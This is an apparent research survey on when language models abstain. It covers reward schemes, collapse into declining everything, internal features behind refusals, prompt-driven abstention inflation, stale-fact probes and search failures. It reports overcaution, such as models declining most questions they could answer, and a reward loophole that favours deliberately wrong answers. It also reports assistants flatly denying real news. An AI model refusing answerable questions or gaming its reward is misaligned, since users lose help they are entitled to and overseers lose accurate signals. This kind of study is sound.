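The 2 points were split between one for an exact match and up to one for overlapping words, so a partly right answer earned some credit. Every reply in the right format earned another half point, which did not affect the choice between answering and abstaining.

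After the training, the small model did better than GPT-4o at the task. It matched the expected reply on 43.4 percent of the easier questions, compared with 40.0 percent for GPT-4o, and on 35.8 percent of the harder ones, compared with 30.0 percent. It also declined more unanswerable questions in the easier set than a version trained only on examples, but in the harder set it avoided abstaining and answered more of them.

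The reward table determines when abstaining pays. Let *u* be the probability that a question has no answer, and *p* the probability that the model would be right if it has one. Ignoring partial credit, abstaining earns *u* on average and answering earns 2*p*(1 − *u*). Abstaining pays when

*u* > 2*p*(1 − *u*), or *p* < *u* / (2(1 − *u*)).

If half of the questions have no answer, the model should abstain whenever *p* is below 50 percent. If 30 percent have none, the threshold falls to about 21 percent, and if 12.4 percent have none, to about 7 percent. If more than two thirds have none, the model should abstain even if it is always right on the rest. A model that can recognise unanswerable questions will use a different *u* for each question. Until it learns to do so, the share of unanswerable questions in training sets the threshold.

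Zhou and colleagues saw how the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions affected the model when they trained it on two versions of the easier set. Unanswerable questions made up 12.4 percent of the original version and 50 percent of the second, which left out some of the answerable ones.

| Unanswerable share in training | Declined, of 322 unanswerable test questions | Declined, of 2,544 answerable test questions | Replies that matched exactly |
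|---|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | 123 | 228 | 43.4% |
| 50% | 322 | 2,544 | 11.2% |

With the balanced data, the model declined every question. The reward rule helps to explain this. The first model answered about 44 percent of the answerable test questions exactly right, just below the 50 percent at which answering would earn as much reward as abstaining under the balanced mix. Partial credit roughly closes that gap, so a model at that level would get almost the same reward for either choice. Earlier in training, when the model was presumably worse, abstaining would have earned more. Zhou and colleagues add that always writing "No Answer" is much simpler to learn than reading a document correctly.

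The original mix did not produce good judgement either, since about two thirds of the 351 questions that the first model declined had an answer. Its caution also did not carry over to another task. On SQuAD, a set of reading questions that does not focus on time, the untrained model declined 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions, though it also declined many answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier TimeQA questions, it declined 11 of the unanswerable ones.

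This reward also doesn't encourage a model to admit that it lacks the information. If a question has an answer, "No Answer" and a wholly wrong answer both earn 0, so guessing can't score lower than declining. The finance minister question always has an answer, so a model trained only on this reward would do best to name someone, even if it had no information about country C.

### Scoring wrong answers and abstentions separately

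TruthRL, Wei and colleagues' method, corrects this by scoring wrong answers below abstentions. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. They compared it with a binary reward that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else.

Both versions use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of replies to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention. Under the binary reward both score −1, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. Under the three-way reward the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. If the other reply were right instead of wrong, the abstention would score below average and become less likely. The three-way reward can therefore encourage abstention on one question and discourage it on another as the model improves, without any fixed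 labels.

On CRAG, a test of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved documents got 49 percent right and 44 percent wrong before training. Training with the binary reward raised the share of right answers to 60 percent but almost eliminated abstention, leaving 40 percent wrong. With the three-way reward, the model got 57 percent right and 19 percent wrong. Compared with the binary reward, that is under 4 points fewer right answers and 20 points fewer wrong ones, which is better unless errors do very little harm. Rewarding only correctness may also help explain why training for reasoning lowered abstention on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that models should decline.

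Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With a reward of *r*, the threshold under the basic rule is (1 + *r*)/2. The last two columns show their results scored with wrong-answer penalties of 1 and 3.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points if *c* = 1 | Points if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
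| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The researchers conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, which is true when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, as in their scoring. The positive reward does better once that penalty exceeds about 1.7 points.

Wei and colleagues tried adding fixed labels back in by rewarding abstention on questions the model had failed in every attempt before training. This lowered the score at *c* = 1 from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the labels, which reflect what the model knew before training and don't change as it learns. Zhu and colleagues found the same dynamic conflict in relabelling.

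Later methods adjust the reward for abstaining instead of fixing it at 0. *TIAR* (2026) sets it by inverting the rewards the model earned on its other attempts at the same question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that use search, and sets the reward for declining at 1 minus the model's estimated chance of being right. It lowers that reward when the model declines too much during training and raises it when the model declines too little. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets the model stop partway through its reasoning and uses a fixed reward, whose size controls how often the model abstains.

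### When a penalty silences the model

Kalai and colleagues recommend higher penalties for wrong answers in tests. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with such penalties can backfire. An ideal learner would answer when its chance of being right exceeded a threshold set by the penalty, and decline otherwise. A real model learns by small adjustments, which can lead it to decline everything.

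Suppose *c* is 3, and the model has a 95 percent chance of being right on half of the training questions and a 10 percent chance on the other half. Answering an easy question earns 0.8 points on average and answering a hard one loses 2.6, so answering everything loses an average of 0.9 points per question. The quickest way to improve the score is to answer fewer questions. If the same internal signal partly determines whether the model answers each question, the model also becomes less likely to answer the easy ones.

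The model then has difficulty recovering. If *P* is its probability of answering a question, the force that training exerts on that decision is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). This factor is 0.25 when *P* is 50 percent but only about 0.01 when *P* is 1 percent. A model that rarely answers a question is rarely rewarded for the correct answers it could give. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's pull contains the same factor and fades at the same time, although many expect it to prevent such a collapse. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

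The researchers tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had to begin each reply by choosing whether to answer or refuse. On 500 questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 100 percent to under 1 percent within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. In a control run, the researchers removed only the rewards on the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100 percent. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as fast and began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps.

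GRPO adds another distortion because it rescales rewards within each group. When a model rarely answers, a group contains at most one answer among many abstentions, and rescaling makes that answer's reward the same size whatever the penalty was. A penalty of 4.5, which should give a threshold of 82 percent, then acts like a penalty of 1, which gives a threshold of 50 percent. How often the model abstains on questions between those two thresholds depends on the group size, which developers choose for other reasons.

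Che and colleagues offer two explanations for why TruthRL did not collapse. First, TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, which the rescaling leaves unchanged. Second, collapse requires that answering every question loses points, which may not hold when the model has documents to consult. Wei and colleagues' figures support the second explanation for Llama with retrieval, where a version that answered every CRAG question got slightly more right than wrong. But without retrieval, such a version got 71 percent wrong, and TruthRL still answered 55 percent of the questions. One difference is that TruthRL's models write refusals in their own words, which Che and colleagues did not test.

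A training set with many questions about events after the cutoff would meet the condition for collapse, since the model gets most of them wrong. Questions from shortly before the cutoff resemble them, so the model could learn to decline those too, as happened with the easy questions in the experiment. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar pattern on financial questions, declining 96 percent even though it could answer many of them when forced. Fixed labels or a high reward for caution could produce the same pattern, so this result doesn't establish the cause.

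The remedy that Che and colleagues propose is to remove abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence *r* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

2*Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *r*)²,

where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is smallest on average when *r* equals the true chance of being right, so honest reports earn the most. The first term keeps the model trying. Without it, a model with a 30 percent chance on a hard question would earn 0.79 on average by reporting 0.3, but a full point by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0. After training, the developer sets a threshold and withholds the answers that fall below it.

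In the smaller model, this raised the share of answers above the threshold from 47 percent to about 80 percent, and accuracy from 43 to 69 percent. In a single run of the larger model, the share reached 98 percent and accuracy 94 percent. The researchers used a simple trained component to read confidence from the model's internal activity, so they have not shown that the method works when a model states its confidence in words. They also tested it only on trivia questions whose answers do not change.

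### Teaching what was knowable by a date

To give a dated answer, a model must sort facts by when they became true, a skill that none of these rewards teaches directly. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, train this skill by asking models to answer from an earlier point in time. For example, a description of Twitter as of May 2015 should not mention that Elon Musk bought it in 2022. The researchers call this kind of error leakage.

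The method trains the model to judge replies instead of writing them. Each example contains a question, a cutoff date and a candidate reply. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, writes a critique identifying anything in the reply that could not have been known by that date, then gives a verdict. Every question about a single event appears in several wordings and with cutoff dates 1, 14 and 30 days before the event. The same reply can therefore be acceptable with one date and unacceptable with another, which ordinary fine-tuning on a single correct answer does not teach.

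After this training, Qwen2.5-7B leaked the later outcome on 0.75 percent of questions about single events, down from 76.75 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced leakage only to 35.5 percent, and GPT-5.4 itself leaked on 22 percent. When the researchers replaced the critiques with ones that checked only whether facts were true, leakage in encyclopedia-style descriptions returned to about its original level, so most of the improvement came from the explanation of dates.

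The low leakage rate could partly reflect abstention, which Ding and colleagues accept as a valid reply when nobody could yet know the outcome. A model that declined every such question would have no leakage. It is somewhat reassuring that the accuracy of the model's claims in the encyclopedia task rose from 62 to 66 percent as leakage fell. A developer could use the method to reduce unhelpful abstention by including "I don't know" among the candidate replies and having the critique step reject it whenever the model had a true answer for the date in question. In the finance minister example, the critique step would reject both "It is A" and "I can't confirm that", and accept "As of January 2026 it was A".

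## What happens inside a model when it declines

A model may decline a question because it lacks the information, or because it is responding to an unfamiliar name or the question's wording. Counting how often it declines doesn't reveal the reason, so researchers study the model's internal activity. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns one long list of numbers into another, and the last list determines the probability of each possible next word. Some patterns in these numbers, called features, correspond to recognisable things such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. Researchers can measure how active a feature is, then strengthen or weaken it to see whether the reply changes.

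### A "can't answer" response that is on by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the features that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline a question. They asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. In the usual chat format, the model replied with an apology and said it could find no definitive record of him. Without that format, it behaved like a simple text predictor and guessed pickleball.

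In the chat version, features related to sports pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards an apology. These features are active when the assistant has too little information or questions a user's premise. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate them directly, so the "can't answer" features seem to be on by default. Unfamiliar names activate them further.

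The researchers then asked the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. His name activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) summarises this as a default refusal that is suppressed when the model recognises a known entity. The original researchers tested the explanation by changing the features directly.

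| Question | Normal reply | Change | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthen the "known" features | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Weaken the "known answer" features | Sometimes a word such as "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Strengthen the "unknown name" features | No refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson, a lesser-known researcher | Declines | Strengthen the "known answer" features | An invented answer |
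| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper he did not write | Weaken the "known" features | Declines |

In the Karpathy case, a misfire produced a false answer. His name weakly activated the "known" features, which suppressed the refusal even though the model could not recall one of his papers. If those features instead stayed too weak when the model had the answer, it would refuse needlessly. The Jordan experiment produced this error artificially, but the researchers did not describe a case that arose on its own.

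They also did not test questions about dates, so we can only infer that the circuit affects answers about events after a cutoff. If it does, it could explain two errors in the finance minister example. If country C and its former minister A are familiar, recognition might suppress the refusal, and the model would name A without accounting for the months since its cutoff. If the user asks about B, whose name hardly appears in the training data, the refusal might not be suppressed. The model could then decline to answer or deny that B was appointed.

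### Whether models rely on these features

Most of the changes in the table had the expected effect, but the third did not. The researchers also had to change the features by much more than they normally vary, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Changes that large can alter a reply through routes the model does not ordinarily use.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this concern on similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found one feature there for known entities and one for unknown entities. When Che and Li strengthened the unknown-entity feature as Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had, abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities rose from 33 to 79 percent. When they set it to a high value that still occurs naturally, abstention on 400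 new questions rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

Copying each feature's natural value between matched questions about known and unknown entities reproduced only 12 percent of the difference in abstention for the unknown-entity feature and 5 percent for the known-entity feature. Neither result was clearly above zero. A broader pattern of activity in Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 89 percent of the difference, but removing that pattern eliminated only 7 percent, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information.

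Che and Li did not test Claude, so their results do not refute the Anthropic account, but they make it less likely that a developer could fix needless abstention by adjusting one feature.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a different order of events in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The test mixed answerable questions with ones that had no definite answer or lacked necessary information. At the end of each question, the researchers measured whether the model favored words that begin an answer or words that begin an abstention. This preference matched the full reply 97.6 percent of the time. They then identified the components that affect this choice, typically about 5 percent of the model.

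The push towards answering built up through roughly the first 80 percent of the layers, even when the model eventually declined. Components that promote declining tended to act later and were often too weak to reverse that push. Declining therefore looks more like a late correction than a default. The two studies used different models, methods and questions, so they do not show whether answering or declining is the default in general.

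Nguyen and colleagues also tried making the models less cautious. When they made the components that promote answering up to three times stronger, needless abstention fell from 32 to 21 percent of answerable questions, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered rose from 30 to 42 percent. Strengthening the other components had the opposite effect.

A small classifier that read the same components cut needless abstention to 12.7 percent and raised the share of correct decisions from 69 to 81 percent. Those figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions that were answered also fell, to about 25 percent. The models therefore contained useful information about when to answer that they did not fully use in their own decisions.

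Declining to answer a factual question may also share part of its mechanism with refusing a request on safety grounds. Itai and colleagues compared matched questions in two small models to find the internal patterns associated with ambiguity, missing knowledge and harmful requests, and found that the patterns overlapped modestly. In one case, Qwen3-4B had expressed doubt when asked about a role that does not exist, but it invented an actress for the role after the researchers weakened the harmful-request pattern. They warn that reducing excessive abstention could accidentally weaken safety refusals. They tested missing knowledge with fictional entities, so they did not establish whether questions about recent events involve the same pattern.

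### Adding an "Unknown" option

A second line of research tests whether models abstain simply because a prompt gives them the option. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this "Abstention Inflation" in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. A version revised in 2026 reports a test in which they gave three models 1,000 logic puzzles from two datasets, FLD and FOLIO. Each puzzle lists some facts and a conclusion, and the model has to decide whether the conclusion is true or false. The researchers then repeated the test with "Unknown" ("Uncertain" in FOLIO) as a third option, although every puzzle had a definite answer.

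| Model | Puzzles | Right without the option | Right with the option | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

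On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 points and the models declined 34.5 percent of the puzzles. They declined 85.1 percent of a separate set of puzzles whose facts did leave the answer open, so they were not declining at random. They also declined more often when a puzzle needed more steps of reasoning.

The option to decline also reduced wrong answers from about 21 to 6 percent. As a result, under the scoring rule in the second section, the option lowers the models' average score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.4 points. With a penalty of 3 points, the models score higher when they can decline, even though they decline too often.

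When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word ("Triangular" or "Cerulean"), abstention changed by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The researchers conclude that the extra option triggers abstention whatever its label. But the prompt still asked whether each conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", so a model could still have linked the odd word to "undetermined". The experiment shows that the label matters little, but it doesn't show whether the abstention comes from the extra option or from the prompt's mention of undetermined answers.

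This difference in wording may also help explain why the effect was so small on multiple-choice questions. Adding "Unknown" as a fifth option to four-choice questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, but those prompts did not mention undetermined answers. Most of these questions also tested knowledge of science or medicine, not formal logic, so the subject may have mattered too.

### Whether the models could have answered

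To find out what the models could have answered, Ling and colleagues gave them the declined puzzles again and asked for either "True" or "False". The models got 66.1 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They would get that score by solving about 32 percent of the puzzles and guessing on the rest. Accuracy ranged from 52.5 percent for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, which could be chance, to 83.4 percent in the best case.

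Even 32 percent may be too high, because the follow-up prompt gave the models a second attempt, with instructions to pay more attention and an assurance that they could work out the answer. The first two runs suggest a lower figure. When the researchers added the option to abstain, correct answers fell by 19.8 points and abstentions rose by 34.5 points. If the option had no other effect, the models had originally answered about 57 percent of the declined puzzles correctly, which implies that they knew the answers to about 15 percent of them.

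The researchers also asked the models why they had declined. In 94.6 to 100 percent of cases, the models said that the puzzle lacked enough information, rather than that it was too hard for them. This was wrong, since every puzzle had an answer. But "Unknown" in a logic puzzle normally means that the facts do not determine the answer, so the explanation mostly repeats the models' original response. It is therefore weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than GPT-5's denials in FinDendro, where the model had to state whether it knew a value.

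### A late override

If a model works out an answer and then declines anyway, the switch to declining should appear late in its processing. Ling and colleagues looked for this switch with a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the numbers at each earlier layer. This estimates which word the model would favour if processing stopped there. They used three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, and required a one-word answer without written reasoning.

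Adding the option to answer "Unknown" raised that answer's estimated probability sharply only in the last eight of 33 layers. At the final layer, the rise on a logarithmic scale was 11.7 in the version trained on example instructions and replies, 5.4 in the base model, and 0.6 in a version that had received only reinforcement learning. The researchers interpret this as the model overriding, in its late layers, an answer it had already reached.

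The probe supports only part of that explanation. It showed where "Unknown" became likely, but did not test whether the middle layers favoured the correct answer. Some rise in the likelihood of "Unknown" is also expected, because only one of the two prompts lists the word. The final preference for "Unknown" was almost as strong on puzzles that the model got wrong without the option as on those it declined, so the measure could not reliably identify needless abstentions.

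The models' written reasoning gives mixed evidence. Ling and colleagues used a separate classifier to determine which answer each piece of reasoning supported. When they added the option to decline, the classifier's error rate over all the puzzles rose only from 34.4 to 37.0 percent, while the models' accuracy fell by 19.8 points. But on the puzzles that the models declined, the reasoning supported the right answer 40.6 percent of the time and the opposite answer 37.4 percent of the time, nearly an even split.

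In one example, the option to answer "unknown" changed GPT-5.4-nano's reasoning as well as its final answer. The model completed a five-fact proof without the option, but when it had the option, it considered only some of the facts and concluded that the answer was unknown.

### The effects of training and size

Ling and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 in four sizes. Instruction tuning trains a model on example replies. In the two smaller sizes, tuning made the model more accurate and more likely to decline. On FLD, abstention rose by about 0.8 to 1.5 points for each point of accuracy gained. In the two larger sizes, the gap in abstention between base and tuned models mostly disappeared, partly because the larger base models declined more often than the smaller ones.

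The researchers suggest that tuning examples do not distinguish questions that nobody could answer from questions that are too hard for the model. In both cases, the example answer is "Unknown" and receives the same approval. This resembles the conflict that Zhu and colleagues found in relabelled training data, where similar questions had opposite labels.

GPT-6 Astra's abstentions on financial questions show that greater size does not guarantee good judgement about time. Those questions had four choices, and Ling and colleagues found little effect in that format, so Abstention Inflation is not an obvious explanation. A company partner also ran the three main models on its own computers, and the researchers note that these performed very differently from the public versions.

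A system prompt that repeatedly mentions outdated information might have a similar effect to the word "undetermined" in the puzzles. This is untested, but researchers could check it by asking the same time-sensitive questions with and without those mentions.

### Signals that a fact has changed

Few studies of time-sensitive questions have examined both abstention and what happens inside the model. Zhou and colleagues, for example, trained models to abstain on questions about time but evaluated only the models' replies. The closest internal evidence comes from Elbadry and colleagues, who studied outdated answers in six models with up to 9 billion parameters.

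Researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff. The data covered 1,342 facts about political leaders, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners. On facts it had not seen in training, the probe scored a changed fact higher than an unchanged one in 80 to 93 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. Chance is 50 percent, and methods based on uncertainty or correctness averaged 49 to 56 percent.

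A model cannot have learned about a change that happened after its training data ended, so the probe must be detecting something that predicts change. The past rate of turnover in a post explains part of the result. For facts that had changed before, that rate alone scored 71 percent and the probe scored 91 percent. For facts that had never changed, the rate was no better than chance, while the probe still scored 78 percent. Elbadry and colleagues did not establish what in the training data produces the signal.

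The signal was almost unrelated to the model's confidence. Removing the patterns associated with uncertainty barely affected the probe. The researchers suggest that models store the signal but don't use it to produce their answers. A model could therefore be confident about A even while its internal activity indicated that the minister may have changed.

Keeping the two signals separate could help an assistant choose whether to answer plainly, answer with a date or decline. Elbadry and colleagues did not test this use or whether the signal affects how often models decline.

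In a simulation that used the probe to decide which answers to check, checking the 20 percent with the highest scores caught 63 percent of the outdated answers, compared with 45 percent for a method based on the model's uncertainty about the first word. The probe can indicate that A may have left office, but the assistant still needs an outside source to find B's name.

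## Search, and facts that cannot be dated with certainty

A search tool can help an assistant answer questions about events after its training cutoff, and often improves its accuracy substantially. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested models on 200 human-checked questions about news from November and December 2025. GPT-5.2 got 21.5 percent right from memory and 74 percent with up to five searches and five page visits. With OpenAI's own search software, it got 90 percent.

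A model's accuracy depends heavily on the search software it uses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 82 percent right with the researchers' search software but only 40 percent with Anthropic's. The researchers could only guess at the reason, because the companies disclose little about how their search services work. These scores don't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

To answer a time-sensitive question through search, an assistant has to decide to search, choose a query, work out the dates of what it finds, reconcile pages that disagree, and write a reply. A mistake at any step can leave the user with an outdated answer or no answer.

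### Deciding to search

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic tested the first step, whether a model searches. It used more than 200 prompts, each in three wordings, about candidates, voting procedures, polls, election dates and key races (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 searched on 92 percent of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 95 percent. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) cites a similar result by Kale (2026), in which four models searched on 87.5 to 93.9 percent of questions that needed a search.

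So each model did not search on roughly 30 to 50 of Anthropic's 600 or so prompts. Without a search, a model might give a stale answer, such as listing candidates who have since withdrawn. It might also decline to answer because the events fall after its cutoff, which is unhelpful if search is on. Anthropic did not publish the replies or report how often the models were right when they did search.

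Questions about the midterms fairly obviously need a search, and all three of Anthropic's published examples name the year. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested requests that give no such hint in *BlindToChange*. They collected deaths and departures from office after the models' cutoffs, then wrote two prompts for each. The direct prompt asked about the change, for example whether Anne Hidalgo was still mayor of Paris. The indirect prompt asked which leaders of European capitals should sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. Hidalgo left office on 28 March 2026, so a list that included her would be wrong.

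The researchers kept an indirect prompt only if the model named the outdated person every time with search off. If the model then dropped that person from its list with search on, it had very probably found the change. The researchers tested eight models at two levels of reasoning effort.

When asked directly about deaths, nearly every model at high effort was right at least 96.5 percent of the time. Accuracy on indirect prompts, with the models' own search tools, was lower than on direct ones by a median of 27.5 points at high effort and 40.5 points at low effort. The gap was smaller for people who had left office, at 15.0 and 18.7 points, perhaps because models treat office-holders as likely to change.

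Many of these failures came from not checking. In a version of the test where all the models shared one search tool, Claude Opus 4.7 did not search on 23 percent of the indirect prompts about deaths, even at high effort, compared with below 8 percent for the other models. It had searched on 92 percent of Anthropic's election prompts, so a high search rate on explicit questions doesn't carry over to requests that merely depend on a recent fact. A user who asks for a letter to the finance minister of country C could get one addressed to A, with no sign that the assistant never checked.

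### The Maduro denials

On 3 January 2026, the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in a military raid. Within hours, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of WIRED, asked several AI assistants about it. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) quotes from WIRED's report. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Perplexity, an AI search service, said that credible reporting did not support the premise of the question and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

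In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the AI critic Marcus notes that Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake. He adds that accurate news reports already existed when Barrett asked, so a search could have found them.

Both assistants denied the raid instead of declining to answer. The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a cutoff of September 2024, so without searching it could truthfully have said that it had no information about a raid. That reply would have prevented the error. A search would have prevented it too, and would also have told Barrett what had happened. A more cautious tone would not have helped, because both assistants already sounded cautious. ChatGPT, for example, blamed the user's "confusion" on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media.

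Perplexity's reply also included a date, which made one part of it true, since Maduro was president in late 2025. But the reply used that fact to reject a report about January 2026, which information from late 2025 could not confirm or rule out. Including a date protects the user only if the assistant also acknowledges that the situation may have changed since then.

WIRED called the errors expected behaviour for models with a training cutoff. CJR disagrees, because its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January and got a correct answer based on a web search. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames the system that decides when to search. A Perplexity spokesperson gave WIRED a similar explanation for that service's error, saying it had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so gave it less computing power.

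CJR's conclusion is plausible, but one repeat test two days later is weak evidence for it, because by then there was far more coverage to find. The search system may also have changed between the two tests. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about the errors and thought OpenAI had already fixed this one. The training cutoff alone does not explain the denials, since other assistants with cutoffs avoided them.

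### Choosing a query and opening pages

An assistant that does search can still use the wrong query. Walters and colleagues give an example from GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. The model was told that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March. The model searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name together with "CEO" and "leadership", received 18 results and opened none of them. It replied that the claim was accurate and cited an old article on the company's site.

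The query contained the outdated name, so it favoured pages that confirmed that name. Searching for "A finance minister" to find country C's minister has the same problem. "Country C finance minister appointed 2026" would be more likely to turn up B, and it would also work if A had stayed in office.

Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, studied legal questions in China, where the answer can depend on which version of a law applied at the time. For a case from 2010, the 2009 and 2023 versions of one article of the Criminal Law lead to opposite conclusions about probation. Adding the year to a query is a simple precaution, but search agents rarely did so on their own. The models were also best at reciting the versions of articles from around 2021 and 2022, near their training cutoffs, so an undated query was unlikely to correct their bias toward those versions.

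More searches help up to a point. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 scored 62.5 percent when allowed one search, 72.5 percent with three and 74.5 percent with seven. Some other models gained much more, partly because they produced invalid output when the search limit was low. An assistant that gives up after one poor query may therefore decline a question it could have answered after a second query.

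The assistant then has to read what it found. Search results come with snippets, short extracts that may be out of date or leave out the key sentence. To measure how much this matters, Walters and colleagues used 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, in areas such as sport, company finance and drug labels. When Luna searched in its normal setting, with OpenAI's search, it opened no page in 54 percent of cases.

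Luna and six set-ups of open models also received the same stored search results. Replies based only on snippets were stale 6.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent when the model cited a page it had opened. For sports facts, the open models' rates were 20.2 and 2.1 percent.

Models may open fewer pages for some kinds of question than for others, so the comparison does not prove that snippets caused the errors. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The open model Gemma 4 31B endorsed an outdated sports claim in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page itself, and in none when the researchers put the page in the prompt. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49. The study's accuracy figures exclude "cannot verify" replies, so it shows how models give stale answers but not how often they declined needlessly.

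### Working out when something happened

To answer a window question, the assistant has to find a page about the event and also establish when it happened. The date on the page is often not the date of the event.

| Evidence | What it dates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | The first version of the page | The event may be much older, and later edits may have changed the text |
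| "Last updated" date | The latest recorded edit | A small correction can make an old story look new |
| Crawl date | The day a program saved a copy | An old page can receive a recent date |
| Date in the text | The event, if the sentence is about it | "Yesterday" and "last month" depend on when someone wrote them |
| Official announcement | The announcement itself | The product may have come out earlier or later |
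| Dated pages from before and after a change | A period that contains the change | The period is wrong if either page has the wrong date |

Researchers who test forecasting ask a model to predict an outcome that people already know, so they must hide every page that reveals it. Many rely on the date filters of search engines. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on 393 questions from a forecasting website, asking Google only for pages from before each question opened. Google returned 38,879 pages, and 33 percent of them contained information from after that date. The figure for DuckDuckGo was 35 percent.

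Some pages contained later information because they had been edited after publication. For example, Google returned a database of missile launches that was first published in 2017, and its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. A 2016 article contained no later information itself, but a "related articles" box beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. A third page was marked as last updated in 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. About 46 percent of pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27 percent for questions from 2025, probably because older pages have had more time to change.

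Updated pages are useful for answering questions about the present, but a date filter may hide them. For example, someone might publish a list of AI model releases in 2023 and still update it every day. A search limited to pages published in the last seven days would miss that list, and the assistant might then report that it found nothing even though the best source was available.

Undated pages create the opposite risk. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a news collection that dates articles by their publication or modification data or, if they have none, by the time of the crawl. This is reasonable if the crawler visits news sites promptly. But if it first saves an undated page from 2024 this week, the collection will date the page to this week.

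Even a correct publication date can be misleading, because people keep writing about events after they happen. When Zhang and colleagues gathered articles about an event, they searched from three days before it to 11 days after. An article from the last seven days may therefore describe a release from two weeks ago. Monthly round-ups and anniversary pieces cover even older events. Some websites also republish old stories unchanged under a new date to attract clicks.

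Time zones can change whether a release near the start or end of a window counts. If a company in California releases a model at 6 pm on 28 November, it is 2 am on 29 November in London. The release counts for a user in London whose seven-day window starts on 29 November, although the company's page says 28 November. The user may also mean the last 168 hours rather than seven calendar days. An assistant can avoid most of this ambiguity by stating the first and last dates it used and marking any release that falls on the boundary.

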